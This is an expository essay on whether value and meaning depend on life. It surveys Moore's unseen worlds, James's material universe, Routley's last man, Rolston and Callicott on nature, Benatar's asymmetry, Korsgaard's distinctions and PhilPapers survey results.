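# Does value depend on life? Whether value and meaning are intrinsic, conditional on life, or set by agents

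## What is being asked when people ask whether value depends on life?

Value, in the broad sense philosophers use, is what makes things good or bad, worth wanting or avoiding. Whether it depends on life is a question for value theory and for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Philosophers often start by imagining a universe of rock, gas and light in which nothing ever lives or feels. Many people judge that nothing in such a universe would matter, because there would be nobody for it to matter to.

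Many people also hold that some values are basic, and the usual argument for this is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping someone in need. Ask why helping is good and the answer may be that it meets a need. Ask why that is good and the answer may be that it brings pleasure, and sooner or later the only answer left is that the thing just is good. If one thing borrows its goodness from a second and the second from a third, something must have goodness that it did not borrow. (A few philosophers resist even this. Monroe Beardsley argued in 1965 that all value is borrowed.)

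The two thoughts are hard to reconcile. A basic value seems to depend on nothing else, but if all value depends on life, then even the most basic value depends on something that might never have existed. Conroy (2025), in *Synthesis*, a post on an online philosophy forum, tried to keep both thoughts by calling life "the necessary condition for all experience, meaning, and judgment" and taking "Life = Good" as an axiom, a basic principle not derived from another. The first reply on the forum began "Whose life?", which is a fair question because "life" can mean several things.

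### What value might depend on

"Life" in this question could mean at least four things. The first is biological life, which bacteria, oak trees and people share. The second is consciousness, the capacity to feel or experience anything. The third is being a valuer, a being that can care about things or take them to be good or bad. The fourth is rational agency. An agent is a being that acts for ends, so every agent is a valuer, and a rational agent can also reason about which ends to have. Three cases show that some of these can be present without others.

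| Case | Biological life | Consciousness | Valuing | Rational agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium | yes | very probably not | disputed | no |
| An animal in pain | yes | yes | yes | no, or very little |
| A bodiless god | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a comet sterilises a planet inhabited only by bacteria. If value depends on biological life alone, the comet may have destroyed something good, but if value depends on consciousness, nothing good or bad has happened there. The two views would differ about many other organisms too if, as most philosophers think, much of life feels nothing. A 2020 poll of professional philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, did not cover bacteria, but 7% accepted or leaned toward the view that some plants are conscious, and 80% rejected or leaned against it. For worms the figures were 24% and 47%, and for fish 65% and 15%.

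A fox caught in a trap is alive, feels pain and pulls to get free, but it does not ask itself whether freedom is worth having. Anyone who thinks its pain is bad, even if no reasoner ever learns of it, does not think that badness requires a rational agent to be present. They may still think that rational agents elsewhere confer the badness, which is a different kind of dependence. This example cannot settle whether the pain is bad because of how it feels or because the fox minds it, since the two occur together in ordinary animals. Separating them requires imagining a stranger case, such as a creature that sees colours and cares about nothing.

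A god without a body is a test case for the claim that value depends on biological life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) describes God, as the Abrahamic faiths commonly understand him, as "a spiritual person". If that person existed alone, before creating anything, there would be no cells or metabolism, but a believer would hardly conclude that nothing good existed. Conscious AI is a secular version of the case. 39% of PhilPapers respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and such systems need not be alive in the biologist's sense. People who say that value depends on life, but would make an exception for gods or conscious machines, probably mean that value depends on a mind.

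A lifeless world is best understood as an imagined universe in which nothing is ever alive or conscious. Because it lacks all four candidates at once, it is useful for testing whether value needs any of them, but it does little to show which one.

### Three ways of depending

Even with the candidate fixed, "depends" has several meanings.

Life may be good in itself. William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value reproduces, begins with life and consciousness as separate items and also includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and much else. If life is good in this way, a lifeless world lacks that good, much as a world without music lacks whatever is good about music, but this doesn't settle whether the other goods on the list depend on life.

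Or life may be a condition for other things being good, which is different from being a condition for their existence. Friendship needs friends, so it could not exist without life. A painting in a sealed vault would still exist after the last person had died, but some would say that it had lost its value, because a painting is good only if somebody can look at it. Life itself does not have to be good in either case.

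Finally, life may be what makes value claims true. On this reading, "pain is bad" is true because of what valuers care about, or would care about on reflection. This claim about the source of value is independent of any claim about which things have value. Someone can hold that pleasure is the only good, and so that nothing is good without conscious beings, but also that pleasure would be good even if every valuer despised it. Someone else can hold that valuers' attitudes make all value claims true and still call a canyon on a dead planet good, because people can value places where nobody lives.

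Krister Bykvist imagined a state of affairs in which there are happy egrets and no one to welcome their happiness, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses for a different purpose. If happiness is good, that state of affairs is good, and its goodness depends on there being creatures that feel, but not on anyone being present who could judge it good. Slogans tend to blur this distinction. *The Frame Before the Question* (Conroy 2025) says that "Life is the precondition of value", which could describe the painting in the vault or the source of all value claims, and an argument for one reading does not establish the other.

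### Good, good for, and good as an end

A thing is good for a being when it is good in relation to that being, as health is good for whoever has it. Calling something good without qualification makes a further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for him even though one might think it bad that he is healthy. Nothing can be good for anyone in a lifeless world, because nobody is in it. The dispute is over whether anything in such a world could be good without being good for someone.

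Some philosophers think this asks for something unintelligible. Peter Geach argued that "good" works differently from "yellow". A yellow bird is both yellow and a bird, but calling someone a good singer means only that they are good at singing. Judith Thomson concluded that whatever is good is good in some way, never just plain good. Michael Zimmerman replies that defenders of unqualified goodness can accept this, because they mean a specifically moral way of being good.

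The word "intrinsic" causes much of the confusion in this subject. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers had run together two distinctions. The first concerns how we value a thing. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means. The second concerns where the value comes from. Something has intrinsic value if its own nature alone gives it that value, and conditional value if it has value only when something outside it is also the case. A thing can therefore be valuable for its own sake, but only under certain conditions. Korsgaard's example was a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which is valuable for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan's was the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which is valuable for its own sake because of its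 history, though that history is not part of its nature as a pen.

If a painting is good only because someone can enjoy it, it does not follow that the painting is a mere means to enjoyment. People who merge the two contrasts, the mistake Korsgaard had in view, will infer that it is. Likewise, if everything good were good only on condition that living beings exist, it would not follow that everything good is merely useful to them. Whether a value with such a condition can still count as basic depends partly on what one means by an axiom.

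In *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, Schwenkenbecher and Rubin (2019) found three uses of "intrinsic value" in arguments about nature. Some writers mean value that is not instrumental, which is roughly final value. Others follow G. E. Moore and mean value that depends only on a thing's non-relational properties; Moore's test was to ask whether the thing would be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". A third group means value that is independent of any valuer. Two people can therefore agree that a forest has intrinsic value and still disagree about whether that value depends on life or on a valuer.

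### Four views of what makes value claims true

Four families of view in metaethics give different accounts of value claims, and so of a lifeless world.

- Realism is the view that some value claims are true independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Realists can disagree about a lifeless world: one who thinks that only pleasure and pain have value will find nothing good or bad in it, and one who thinks that beauty has value of its own may find a good deal.
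- Constructivism is the view that value claims are true because of what follows from the standpoint of beings who value. For a constructivist, something in a lifeless world is good only if the standpoint of valuers, who may be ourselves looking on in imagination, supports valuing it.
- Expressivism is the view that value judgements express attitudes and do not describe value facts. For an expressivist, "nothing in a lifeless world would be good" voices an attitude toward such a world, and people who care unconditionally about wild places will reject it.
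- Error theory is the nihilist view that value claims purport to state facts and that none of them is true. Error theorists find nothing good or bad in a lifeless world, and nothing good or bad in a crowded one either.

Expressivism is the hardest of these views for newcomers to understand, and LeBar, in *Ethical Value*, compares value with humour to explain it. We can accept that funniness is not a property in the world for us to detect and still find jokes funny. Those who trace value to our attitudes say the same of moral value, and expect us to go on condemning cruelty and praising kindness. Realists reply that much more depends on what we find evil than on what we find funny.

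Only the error theorist's verdict on the lifeless world follows from the theory alone, and it has nothing to do with the absence of life. The constructivist's verdict is the most surprising, because constructivists hold that valuers make value claims true, yet they can still say that a world without valuers has value. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin explain how. Suppose that the norms we would accept after bringing our beliefs and values into balance require us to value nature unconditionally. Then "if no one valued nature, nature would have no value" is false, because we assess the imagined world by the norms we actually have. They concede that the constructivist may then have to give up the idea that nature's value is independent of valuers altogether. A critic will say that the value of the canyon on the dead planet therefore still depends on us.

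Philosophers use "realism" in different senses, which affects how one reads surveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines realists only as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Constructivists can accept both points, so on this definition they can count as realists. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* classes them as anti-realists because they deny that moral facts exist objectively.

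### Meaning in life and the purpose of life

People who ask whether anything matters without life often go on to ask whether life has a meaning, which is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the meaning of life distinguishes the meaning *in* a person's life from the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether the human species as a whole has a point. Existential nihilism is the view that life as a whole has no purpose or meaning. It does not entail error theory, because a person can think both that humanity is here for no reason and that torture is truly bad.

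Most analytic philosophers who write on the subject are interested in meaning in life, which they generally treat as a final value that comes in degrees and differs from both happiness and moral rightness. A person plugged into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant illusions, might be very happy, but few would call that life meaningful. Someone who makes a scientific discovery or becomes an excellent dancer may add meaning to their life without becoming more virtuous. Since this meaning belongs to somebody's life, a lifeless world trivially contains none. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person's own caring is enough to make a life meaningful, or whether something outside the person is also needed.

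### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take its most recent survey, in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. The percentages below include everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer. They can add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

| Question | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | 1,719 | moral realism 62.1%, moral anti-realism 26.1%, other 12.7% |
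| Morality | 1,024 | naturalist realism 31.6%, non-naturalism 26.6%, constructivism 20.8%, expressivism 10.6%, error theory 5.3%, other 17.9% |
| Meaning of life | 1,725 | subjective 33.0%, objective 32.1%, nonexistent 16.1%, other 29.2% |

LeBar explains that naturalist realists take ethical values to consist in familiar facts about the natural world, while non-naturalists take them to be real properties that the natural sciences cannot detect. Between 52% and 58% of respondents to the more detailed question chose at least one of these two views, a little below the 62% who chose realism on the simpler question. The gap may arise because the two groups of respondents were not identical, but some constructivists may also have counted themselves as realists on the simpler question.

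The survey had no question about whether value depends on life, and a realist could answer either way. But realism is the majority view, so anyone who takes it as obvious that valuers create all value disagrees with most of the profession.

No answer to the question about the meaning of life won a majority. About 553 respondents chose "objective" but only about 335 endorsed theism, so at least 218 of those who chose "objective" were not theists. The question also did not distinguish between the two senses of meaning. A philosopher who thinks that the species has no purpose but that many people lead meaningful lives could reasonably have picked any of the three answers. This may be one reason so many chose "other".

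## Would a world without life contain anything good or bad?

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that nothing is good except in relation to some conscious being. People call scenery good because it is beautiful, but he denied that anyone would think it rational to make nature beautiful if nobody could ever contemplate it. He accepted that an artist may work without thinking of an audience, and that there may be a standard of beauty valid for all minds, but such a standard would not mean that beauty exists where there are no minds.

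He knew that some people call the whole universe very good, as the Creator does in Genesis. He objected in a footnote that ethics has to guide choices, so it has to treat some parts of the universe as less good than they might be. He saw no grounds for ranking one thing that feels nothing above another when they are considered by themselves.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) asked the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, trees and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the beauty or be repelled by the filth. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that anyone able to produce it instead of the ugly one ought to do so.

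Sidgwick's principle was universal, so a single exception would refute it. Moore granted that nobody will ever face this choice, and that in real life something more important than unseen beauty is always at stake. He also granted that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it. Neither concession helps Sidgwick, because if unseen beauty makes any difference to how good a world is, then some good lies outside human life.

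Moore based the comparison on his method of isolation, which tests whether a thing would still be good if it existed entirely alone. He ranked two things by imagining each alone and comparing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the purpose was to keep a thing's relations to other things from influencing the judgement. The method therefore misses anything whose final value is conditional, such as Korsgaard's frying pan.

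Moore's comparison also does not show that unseen beauty is good, which is what he wanted to establish. Suppose that the beautiful world is worth 0 and the heap of filth is worth −5. The beautiful world is then better, although nothing in it is good. Someone who shares Moore's preference therefore has to accept only that unseen things can differ in value.

Moore himself lost confidence in this judgment. In *The Ideal*, the final chapter of the same book, he wrote that unseen beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912, in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics*, he had concluded that apparently nothing is intrinsically good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing is intrinsically bad unless it contains feeling. He still thought so in 1942, when he wrote that no state of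 affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). Moore thus came to opposite conclusions about the same pair of worlds, and his example gives no way of telling which one is wrong.

The change weakened Moore's position less than one might expect, because he also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a landscape with nobody in it is worth 0 and admiring an imaginary landscape is worth 2. Admiring the real landscape might still be worth 20, with the extra 18 coming from the combination. Consciousness can therefore be necessary for anything to have value without being the only thing that affects how much value there is. Sidgwick had argued that pleasure must be the only ultimate good because a world without consciousness, and so without pleasure, would be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia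 of Philosophy entry points out that Moore could accept the premise and still reject the conclusion.

### A universe of physical facts

William James reached the opposite verdict in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), twelve years before Moore described his two worlds. James imagined a universe that contains only physical and chemical facts and has always existed, with no God or interested spectator. He thought it made no sense to call one state of that universe better than another, because physical facts either exist or do not, and none of them makes it true that another ought to exist.

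James argued that values appear once a lifeless world gains one sentient being. Whatever this being feels to be good is good, and no outside standard could make it mistaken, although its ideals may conflict with one another. A second being may have a separate set of goods, and an obligation arises as soon as one being makes a claim on the other. James then imagined everything destroyed except one rock with "two loving souls upon it". He thought that while those two lived, the rock would have as complete a moral life as any universe could have. On his view, value requires at least one mind but does not require God.

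A follower of Moore can accept James's claim that "betterness is not a physical relation". Moore also denied that goodness is a physical property, and he compared it with numbers, which he thought have a kind of being without existing anywhere. A lifeless solar system with seven planets has a prime number of planets, although being prime is not a physical relation and nobody is there to count. James therefore needs a further premise, his theory that value comes from demands, which only a being with desires can make. Anyone who accepts that theory will agree that a purely material universe contains nothing good or bad, as will anyone who accepts Sharon Street's later claim that nothing was valuable before living things began to value. But Moore argued that calling a thing intrinsically good is never the same as reporting somebody's attitude to it, and James's example of a material universe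 gives him no reason by itself to change his mind.

The solitary being is a harder case for James. Suppose it is an addict who feels that only the next dose is good. On James's account the dose really is good, because nobody else exists to disagree. Many people will think the addict could be wrong about this, yet agree with James that nothing would be good if the addict did not exist. They accept that value needs a sentient being, but not that the being's feelings determine what is valuable.

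### Does the reader bring a spectator along?

Readers of Moore's example enjoy imagining the sunsets and feel a little sick imagining the filth. Their preference for the beautiful world may only reflect these reactions.

The simplest form of the charge, that imagining a scene puts a spectator into it, fails. People can picture the Earth before there were any animals without supposing that anyone was there to see it. If imagining a scene did add a spectator, nobody could think about an unseen place, and James could not have described his material universe.

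The charge is more serious as a point about evidence. Moore chose the contents of his ugly world by how they affect people, filling it with whatever is "most disgusting to us, for whatever reason". A reader from a species that admires dung heaps and finds sunsets revolting would presumably prefer that world. Moore could answer that either this reader or the human one is mistaken, since *The Ideal* treats admiration for ugly qualities as an error of taste. But he also defined beauty as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. By that definition, calling an unseen world beautiful means that contemplating it with admiration would be good in itself, so the claim still refers to a possible spectator.

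Some philosophers think a lifeless world could contain good things because value requires only a possible spectator. Nicholas Rescher held that an unseen sunset has value because anyone there could enjoy it. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), held that all values depend in some way on the preferences of valuers, but that these valuers are ideal and "need in no way exist". Lamb objects that Rescher has merely extended a human-centred view of value to other possible worlds. The objection seems fair if the aim was to find value independent of human enjoyment, as Moore's was in 1903.

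James guarded against the same problem by telling his readers to leave out their "private interests" when comparing worlds without minds, because the philosopher who compares them is a mind. But a reader who sets aside all his own responses cannot test Moore's claim, since those responses were the only evidence for it. Moore's example may therefore reassure people who already believe in unseen value, but it should not persuade anyone who finds James's theory plausible.

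### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who kills, perhaps painlessly, every animal and plant he can reach. In Lamb's reconstruction of the argument, Routley was attacking a principle he found at the core of Western ethics: people may do as they wish as long as they do not harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man harms no other person, so the principle permits the killing. Routley thought the killing was wrong and concluded that the principle is false.

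Routley added a case in which the last people have ordinary motives, because a reader might object to the last man's motives and not to the result. These last people are numerous and know that radiation has made them sterile. They exterminate the wild animals and fish and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep everyone employed. Routley thought they too behave badly. Don Mannison, an early critic, asked what anyone could say to people who did not share this reaction. He argued that a survey of reactions would not show which was right. He himself held that a world without valuers contains no values.

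The last man case is a poor test of whether value needs life. Routley claimed that the last man acts wrongly, and an act can be wrong without making the world worse. Many of the victims are also sentient. Even a painless death deprives an animal of whatever it would have enjoyed, so someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good can condemn the last man too. Routley and his co-author Val Routley later saw that they needed a wilderness without sentient creatures to rule this out. To test whether value needs life, the last man would have to destroy something lifeless, such as a canyon on a dead planet. Many people who would object to destroying the forest might not object to destroying the canyon. Lamb suspects that even ardent environmentalists would find it odd to say that the molten rock deep inside the Earth has intrinsic value.

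Robert Elliot, another early commentator, defended the view that value depends on valuers by pointing out that people had lived in the last man's world before he died. In Elliot's account, a thing can be valuable when nobody is alive, so long as somebody values it at some time. A forest that outlives the human race could therefore be good because people once cared about it. This argument does not extend to a world in which nobody ever cares about anything.

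### Value in nature, with or without valuers

Philosophers who condemned the last man still had to explain where the value of nature comes from. J. Baird Callicott began *Intrinsic Value in Nature* with the Devil's Hole pupfish, a desert fish that was losing its water to irrigation. Edwin Pister, a government biologist, and his allies took its case to the United States Supreme Court and won, but people often asked him what good the fish was. Callicott and Holmes Rolston III both thought that such a creature matters for its own sake, but they disagreed about the source of its value (Benzoni 2009, *The Moral Worth of Creatures*). Callicott thought that human beings are the source of value but not the only things that have it. People can value the fish for itself, but if nobody valued it, it would have no value. Rolston thought that the value existed before any human being did.

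Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, complains that "intrinsic" is the wrong word for what Callicott describes, because nothing in a tree changes when people start to value it. He argues that wild animals value things without help from people, as a mother bat values her pup and the insects she catches. Plants are a harder case, because they feel nothing. But a tree repairs its wounds, makes toxins that keep grazers away, and resists death. Rolston finds it hardly coherent to say that sunlight and soil nutrients benefit the tree but may have no value to it. He concludes that there can be value without valuers, just as there can be history without a historian. On this view, there was value on Earth before anything could feel.

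This shows most clearly that some things are good for trees. It does not follow that a flourishing tree is good without qualification. Oil is good for an engine, but hardly anyone thinks a smoothly running engine matters for its own sake. Benzoni similarly objects that even if a creature has a good of its own, this does not directly imply that people owe it moral consideration. He also charges Callicott with relativism. If human valuing is the source of all value, it is hard to explain why people who don't care about the pupfish are making a mistake.

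Part of the dispute is over the word "valuer". Rolston suggests using it for anything that can produce value, which would make a forest full of valuers. He also finds less value in lifeless matter than his slogan suggests. He admits that it is hard to find much value in an isolated clod of earth, and says that dirt matters as part of the system that produced living things. He does find value wherever there is "positive creativity", which might include the formation of stars. But as Benzoni reads him, his case for valuing non-living things depends on the value of the living things they produce or support. That case would not apply to a universe that never produced any life.

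Benzoni proposes, following Alfred North Whitehead, that the basic units of reality are momentary events and that each event is a subject of experience. On this view, everything else, even an electron, is made up of these events. Value would then need a subject, but not necessarily a human one. If he is right, a universe of rock and gas contains experience, and a world with matter but no experience is impossible.

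Few of these cases are lifeless in the strict sense of never containing a living or conscious being.

| Case | People | Other conscious beings | Other living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's beautiful world | never any | not ruled out | trees |
| Moore's heap of filth | never any | not ruled out | not ruled out |
| James's material universe | never any | never any | none mentioned |
| James's rock | two | none | none |
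| The world after the last man | none any longer | none, if he succeeds | none, if he succeeds |
| The Earth before human beings, in Rolston | none yet | yes, in time | yes |

Only James's material universe is clearly lifeless. Moore's two worlds would be lifeless too if we replaced the trees with bare rock and kept microbes out of the filth, and these changes would barely weaken his argument. A world that lacks only people is a much weaker test because it could still contain many happy animals.

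### Zero is not the same as no value

There are at least four views on the value of a lifeless world. James held that value words do not apply to such a world. In 1903, Moore held that it could contain some good. His 1912 position implies that it is neither good nor bad, which *Intrinsic Value* calls indifferent and assigns a value of 0. Pessimists hold that it would be better than a world with suffering in it.

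James's verdict and the zero verdict are easy to confuse, because both deny that a lifeless world contains anything good or bad. They differ once we compare it with inhabited worlds. Call a lifeless world Rock. In a second world, Garden, there are 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, which makes +6. In a third, Pit, there are 3 of happiness and 8 of suffering, which makes −5. (The units are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things exactly.)

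| Verdict on Rock | Rock | Garden | Pit | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value words do not apply | no value | +6 | −5 | Garden, Pit; Rock has no place |
| Its value is zero | 0 | +6 | −5 | Garden, Rock, Pit |
| It contains some good | +1 | +6 | −5 | Garden, Rock, Pit |

If Rock is worth zero, it is 5 units better than Pit and 6 units worse than Garden, but if value words do not apply to it, it has no value to compare with theirs. Similarly, someone with an empty bank account is better off than someone five pounds overdrawn, but a stone has no account and is neither richer nor poorer than anyone. The third verdict ranks these three worlds in the same order as the second. The two differ on a barely happy world worth +0.5, which is better than Rock on the second verdict and worse on the third.

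This is a problem for James's view. Most people would say that an empty universe is better than one that holds nothing but torture, but they cannot say so if value words do not apply to the empty universe. They can still say that the torture would be bad, and that this is a reason not to create the universe that contains it. James might add that the people in Pit wish that nothing existed, and that their wish makes it true that nothing would be better. But this is true only if Pit exists. If Rock exists instead, nobody is there to have the wish, and James cannot say that anyone has been spared something worse. The zero verdict avoids this difficulty, which is a good reason to prefer it.

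### Would a lifeless world be better than ours?

Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the Moon. He invited anyone who thought that pleasure outweighs pain to compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten. If suffering does outweigh happiness, our world is like Pit, and a value of zero is enough to make Rock better. Schopenhauer also held that pleasure only relieves a want or pain. If so, Garden's 10 units of happiness are not a positive good, and no inhabited world can score above zero. Few people would accept that a pleasure is only relief when no want came before it, as with an unexpected smell of flowers.

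In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding a life's pain, and missing its pleasure is no disadvantage because nobody is deprived. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm if the life will contain any pain, even a single pinprick outweighed by happiness. Benatar was writing about beings who might come to exist, but if we extend his comparison to whole worlds, Rock is better than both Garden and Pit.

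His main evidence is that the asymmetry explains other common beliefs. Most of us think we have a duty not to create a person who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. We are sorry for people who suffer in distant places, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The main reply is that Benatar uses two standards. If the absence of pain is good because it is better than pain, then by the same standard the absence of pleasure is worse than pleasure. If the absence of pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived, then the absence of pain is not good either, because nobody is relieved. Used consistently, either standard puts Rock below Garden and above Pit, as the zero verdict does. Treating absent pain as a good in its own right also has the strange result that an empty cubic metre of space contains a great many goods,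 one for each pain that nobody is having there.

Benatar answers that a symmetrical view cannot explain why we have no duty to create happy people. But there are other explanations. A miserable person can complain that we created them, whereas a person we never create has no complaint. Duties not to harm may also be stronger than duties to benefit. Both explanations concern what we owe to people, and neither requires an empty world to contain anything good.

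## Can a value be basic if it depends on life?

By 1912 Moore had come to agree with Sidgwick and James that a universe without consciousness would contain nothing good. If they were right, everything good depends on something that might never have existed. Whether a value can still be basic depends on whether "basic" refers to a thing or a principle, because the two can depend on life in different ways. A basic thing, such as a pleasure or a friendship, is one that people value for its own sake. A basic principle, such as "pain is bad", is one that people accept without deriving it from another.

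### Moore's rule

In his 1922 paper *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore held that whether a thing has intrinsic value, and how much, depends only on the thing's own nature. Its value therefore stays the same in all circumstances, and anything exactly like it has the same value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier philosophers were less strict. They agreed that a thing good as an end cannot owe that goodness to its effects, but they seemed to let other relations count. A belief might be better for being true, although its truth depends on the world outside the believer, and a pleasure might be worse because a bad person feels it. W. D. Ross accepted Moore's rule, while A. C. Ewing thought value theory does better without it.

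Moore's rule is compatible with the most familiar values that depend on life, such as pleasure. A pleasure is always somebody's, so even in Moore's isolation test, a universe containing only one pleasure would also have to contain the being who felt it. That being is therefore not an outside condition of the pleasure in the way that visitors are an outside condition of a museum's usefulness. A hedonist can follow the rule, call pleasure good by its own nature, and add that a lifeless world contains nothing good. The rule causes trouble only for things that could exist without any living being but seem to owe their value to one.

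### An exact copy of Lincoln's pen

Korsgaard argues that the distinction between ends and means is different from the distinction between unconditional and conditional goods. Kant's view of happiness shows the difference. People want happiness for itself, but Kant thought that a wicked person's happiness is not good, so for him happiness is an end whose goodness has a condition. In Korsgaard's reading, Moore and Kant both saw that these were two distinctions, but Moore denied that anyone's interest in a thing could make it good as an end. Korsgaard sides with Kant, whom she reads as holding that rational choice can do so.

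Kagan's example of Lincoln's pen challenges Moore more directly. By Moore's rule, exact duplicates must have the same intrinsic value, so a perfect copy of the pen would have as much as the original. Most people would still treasure the original more, though it writes no better. If they are right to treasure it for its own sake, it has final value that the copy lacks, and that value cannot be intrinsic.

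Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add the examples of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and a wilderness that people have never touched. They argue that such things are not merely useful for putting us in touch with something else, since we might value a wilderness we could never visit. Monroe Beardsley had earlier argued that nobody values a rare stamp for its own sake, because the Post Office could destroy its value by printing a few hundred million more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this assumes the very point in dispute, that only a thing's own features can make it valuable for its own sake. Michael Zimmerman has a better objection. He asks why rarity should make the stamp valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters, which is also a relation to other things, does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this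 a fair worry and leave it to a theory of which things are actually good.

### What makes a thing good and what lets it be good

People who call life the source of a thing's value may mean that life is among the features that make the thing good, or that the attitudes of living beings explain why its features make it good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that Korsgaard and Kagan confused these two claims, and they use chess to distinguish them. A bishop's move is legal because of how the pieces are arranged on the board. Human conventions explain why that arrangement makes the move legal, but they are not part of the arrangement. Similarly, a crystal might be good because of its shape alone, while people's preferences explain why that shape makes it good. The crystal's value would then depend only on its own nature, as Moore required, even though people had conferred it.

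They add that preferences, unlike the rules of chess, can apply to worlds where nobody has preferences, so a canyon on a dead planet could be good. Conversely, a thing's value can depend on something outside it without being subjective, a point that Langton (2007) develops from Korsgaard's two distinctions. For example, the history of Lincoln's pen lies outside the pen, but nobody can change that history by feeling differently about it today.

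Jonathan Dancy described another role that life could play. He distinguished the features that make a thing good from those that only enable other features to do so, and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) illustrates the distinction with a promise. If Ann promised to drive Ben to the station, her promise is her reason to drive him. It gives her a reason only if Ben did not extract it by threats, but the absence of threats is not a second reason to drive him. If it were, Ann would have a reason to do anything that nobody had threatened her into promising.

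Life might be an enabling condition in this sense. A painting is good because of its colours and composition, but these may make it good only while someone can see it. The existence of people would then be a condition for the painting's value, but not one of the reasons it is good. Dancy was willing to call such value intrinsic because it comes from the painting's own features, even though changes elsewhere can remove it. Moore would have refused, because he held that intrinsic value cannot vary with circumstances.

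| How life enters | Example | Does the value depend only on the thing's own nature? |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the good thing | a pleasure, which somebody has to feel | yes |
| As part of what makes it good | a pen with a place in human history | no |
| As an enabling condition | a painting that is good only while somebody can see it | no |
| As what explains why its features count | a crystal whose shape people prefer | yes |

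Conditionalists, who think that a thing's final value can depend on conditions outside it, can accept all four examples as good for their own sake. Followers of Moore dispute this for the pen and the painting.

### How Mooreans reply

They usually reply that the value belongs to a state of affairs, the existence of a pen with this history, rather than to the pen itself. The history is part of that state of affairs, so the state can be good by its own nature, which is consistent with Moore's rule. The same reply works for the painting if the good state of affairs is that someone is enjoying it. This view is attractive partly because values are easier to add up when they all belong to the same kind of thing. Preferences also seem to concern states of affairs, since someone who prefers an apple to an orange usually prefers to eat the apple.

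Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this reduction gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is good. It is also unclear which state of affairs has the value. People who treasure Diana's dress may believe that nobody should destroy it, but not that the world is better for containing it. The reduction seemed necessary only because philosophers assumed that valuing something means preferring or promoting it. People also cherish, respect and look after things, and they direct these responses at the dress or the wilderness itself.

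In *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, Bradley (2006) holds that Mooreans and Kantians have different concepts of intrinsic value, and he suspects that many of these disputes are therefore not real disagreements. Mooreans apply the term to states such as somebody's being pleased, and hold that we should bring about as much intrinsic value as we can. Kantians apply it to beings such as persons, and hold that we owe them respect. The distinction seems right about persons, since respecting a friend does not mean producing more friends.

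Miles Tucker challenges the pen example more directly, in a paper discussed in the blog post *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016). On one standard account, whatever has final value must merit our caring about it for itself. Tucker argues that accounts of this kind cannot imply that the pen has final value. His argument has some force, since a person who treasures the pen because of emancipation could be said to care about it for emancipation's sake. But a person can care about a thing because of its history without using it for anything. A widow may treasure a letter because her husband wrote it, and it would be strange to say she does not really care about the letter.

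This dispute matters less than one might expect for values that depend on life, because both sides believe in something good as an end that no lifeless world could contain. The conditionalist says that the painting is good as an end, provided somebody can see it, while the Moorean says that the real end is somebody's enjoyment of the painting. The regress from helping to meeting a need to pleasure also requires no more than this. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, it shows at most that some things are good for their own sake, not that they would be good whatever else existed.

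They also distinguish intrinsic value from what they call essential value, the value a thing has in every possible world in which it exists. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Pleasure would have essential value if it were good in every possible world where someone feels it, even though in many worlds nobody does. The claim that pleasure has essential value is itself a principle, and a principle may be basic even if the things it covers do not always exist.

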